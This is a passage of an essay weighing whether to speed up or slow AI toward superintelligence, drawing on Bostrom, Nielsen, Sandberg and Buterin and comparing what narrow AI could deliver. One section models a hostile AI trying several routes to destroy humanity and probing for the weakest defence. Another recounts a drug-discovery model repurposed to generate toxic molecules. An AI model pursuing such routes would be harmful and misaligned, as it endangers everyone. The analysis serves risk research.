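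Speeding up a good technology is easier than stopping a bad one, because it doesn't require everyone to agree. Suppose that 50 laboratories consider a dangerous project, and that each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one does so is about 92%, compared with 23% if there are only five laboratories. Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas call this the "unilateralist's curse". The same effect helps protective projects, since if 50 funders each have only a 5% chance of supporting a new vaccine, there is still a 92% chance that at least one will.

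Optimists avoid the curse if they rely only on acceleration, but not if they also want to slow AI. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide and enforce. Training the most powerful AI models does require enormous data centres, but almost everyone wants the results, and several companies and governments would have to agree to a ban.

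Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of imperfect bans. A lock is still useful even if it won't stop a determined burglar. He also observes that a technology's commercial potential isn't fixed, because public opposition can make it too expensive to develop. Restricting the supply of chips is another way to slow AI. The Dutch company ASML has an effective monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced chips, and in 2018 the American government began pressing for restrictions on sales of these machines to China. Nielsen thinks a rival might need more than a decade to catch up. Determinism is therefore a weak objection to delaying superintelligence by a few years, but a much stronger one to a permanent ban.

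### When the same AI brings the cures and the danger

It is difficult to speed up good technologies and slow bad ones if they are the same technologies. Nielsen gives several examples from outside AI. A country with a defensive missile shield might attack first because it no longer feared retaliation. An army could vaccinate its own soldiers and then release the disease. Brain–computer interfaces are ambiguous too, since a company or government might use them to control people.

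AI is an especially hard case because it has so many uses. Sandberg concedes that his approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and usually mixed. Even safety research can speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, showed how to train an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. The method made language models better at following instructions and helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, which brought far more money into the race to develop AI.

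A technique that advances both safety and AI capabilities can still be worth developing if it helps safety more. Suppose that safety researchers need eight more years and that developers will build superintelligence in six. A discovery that saves three years of safety work but brings superintelligence one year closer would leave both five years away, so the safety work would be finished just in time. If the discovery saved one year on each side, the safety work would still finish two years late. Researchers can seldom estimate such effects in advance, and a laboratory that wants to publish or sell a technique has an incentive to judge them optimistically.

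Nielsen suggests that varied, independent groups should judge whether a project really reduces risk, and keep reassessing it as circumstances change. Without such checks, any AI company could call its next model defensive, since the model would surely find some software flaws and help design some vaccines.

### Discoveries that no defence can match

Buterin's optimism depends on defence keeping up with attack. He observes that one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one solves, provided people make the effort. London had terrible smog in 1952 and has much cleaner air today. But people cleaned the air after the smog had killed thousands of Londoners, and after an extinction nobody would be left to fix the problem.

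Nielsen worries about recipes for ruin. Whether a cheap method of mass killing is one depends partly on what else exists. A virus might devastate one population and hardly affect another that is already immune, and long-range missiles would be much less frightening if reliable shields had come first. In such cases, inventing things in the right order can remove the danger, as Bostrom and Buterin hope.

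But Nielsen also describes "dominant" recipes, which are extremely hard to defend against whatever other technologies people have. If such a recipe exists, the only protection may be to avoid discovering it by suppressing the branch of science that leads to it. He considers an easily made form of grey goo a plausible candidate. He argues that something like it has happened at least twice on Earth, when life first spread and when early microbes filled the air with oxygen.

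Nobody knows whether dominant recipes exist, and Nielsen doesn't claim to have proved that they do. His evidence for the general danger includes an experiment in which researchers accidentally made mousepox, a relative of smallpox, far more lethal. Later work made it deadly even to vaccinated mice. A defender who has to prepare for every possible virus has a harder task than an attacker who needs only one.

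Defence in one area also can't fully compensate for weakness in another. Suppose a hostile AI could try to destroy humanity in four ways, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one would succeed is about 34%. Perfect defences against three of them would reduce it to 10%, a huge improvement but still far too high, and all of the remaining risk would come from the fourth.

A superintelligence would be good at finding the weakest defence, so defences built in advance are most useful against people who misuse weaker AI and against an AI only slightly cleverer than its opponents. They could also gain time, since an AI that had to overcome secure computers and well-filtered buildings might need longer and be easier to notice. But someone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's account of superintelligence can't rely on these defences and would have to slow AI as well.

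### What narrow AI could deliver

Transhumanists would lose much less from slowing superintelligence if narrower AI could provide most of what they want. Narrower AI would then be what Sandbrink and colleagues call a substitute. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps biologists understand diseases and design drugs, but it can't make plans or reason about other subjects.

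For an ordinary drug, superintelligence might offer only a modest benefit over narrow AI. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test. If narrow AI cuts discovery to one year, patients wait nine years instead of twelve. An AI that discovered drugs instantly would save them only one more year unless it also shortened the trials. But roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. A superintelligence that could predict which ones would work might produce several times as many successes from the same number of trials. This could matter a great deal for ageing, which has many interacting causes.

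| Transhumanist aim | What narrow AI could do | What people might lose without superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Curing most diseases | Predict protein shapes, suggest drugs, read scans | Some speed, and better choices of what to test |
| Ending ageing | Help with each of its causes | Perhaps decades |
| Modest enhancement | Find relevant genes, decode brain signals | Fairly little |
| Uploading | Trace neurons in images of the brain | Probably many decades |
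| Minds far beyond the human range | Very little directly | Most of the aim, until enhancement or uploading succeeds |

Uploading illustrates how much narrow AI still has to do. In 2024 scientists published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, after software had traced most of its neurons and people had corrected the mistakes. The fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and a human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. If the largest brain that scientists could map doubled in size every year, they would need about 19 years to reach a human one. They would still have to learn how to turn the map into a working simulation.

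Narrow AI can also be dangerous. In 2022, researchers at an American drug company took a program that normally avoided toxic molecules and set it to look for them instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 potentially deadly molecules, including the nerve agent VX. A person had to choose that aim, so using narrow AI as a substitute reduces the danger of an AI acting on its own much more than the danger of misuse.

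Keeping AI narrow may be the harder problem. Buterin wants "AI-as-tools" instead of highly autonomous agents, but customers will often pay more for an agent that completes a whole project than for a tool that needs supervision. Companies already sell general models that write software, search the scientific literature and run other programs, including specialised ones like AlphaFold. Most proposals to stop superintelligence would leave these models in use, so the practical alternative is a mixture of narrow tools and today's general AI. That mixture could bring more benefits than narrow AI alone, though some of the risks would remain.

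How much a transhumanist would lose by forgoing superintelligence depends on what they want most. Ageing causes about two thirds of all deaths, or about 40 million a year. If defeating it took 20 years longer without superintelligence, about 830 million more people would die, which equals the expected deaths from a 10% chance of killing everyone alive today. Someone who mainly wants to escape old age could therefore accept better drug-discovery programs instead if they thought superintelligence was riskier than that, or if they expected a shorter delay. Those programs would do very little for someone who mainly wants to think thoughts that no human brain can hold.
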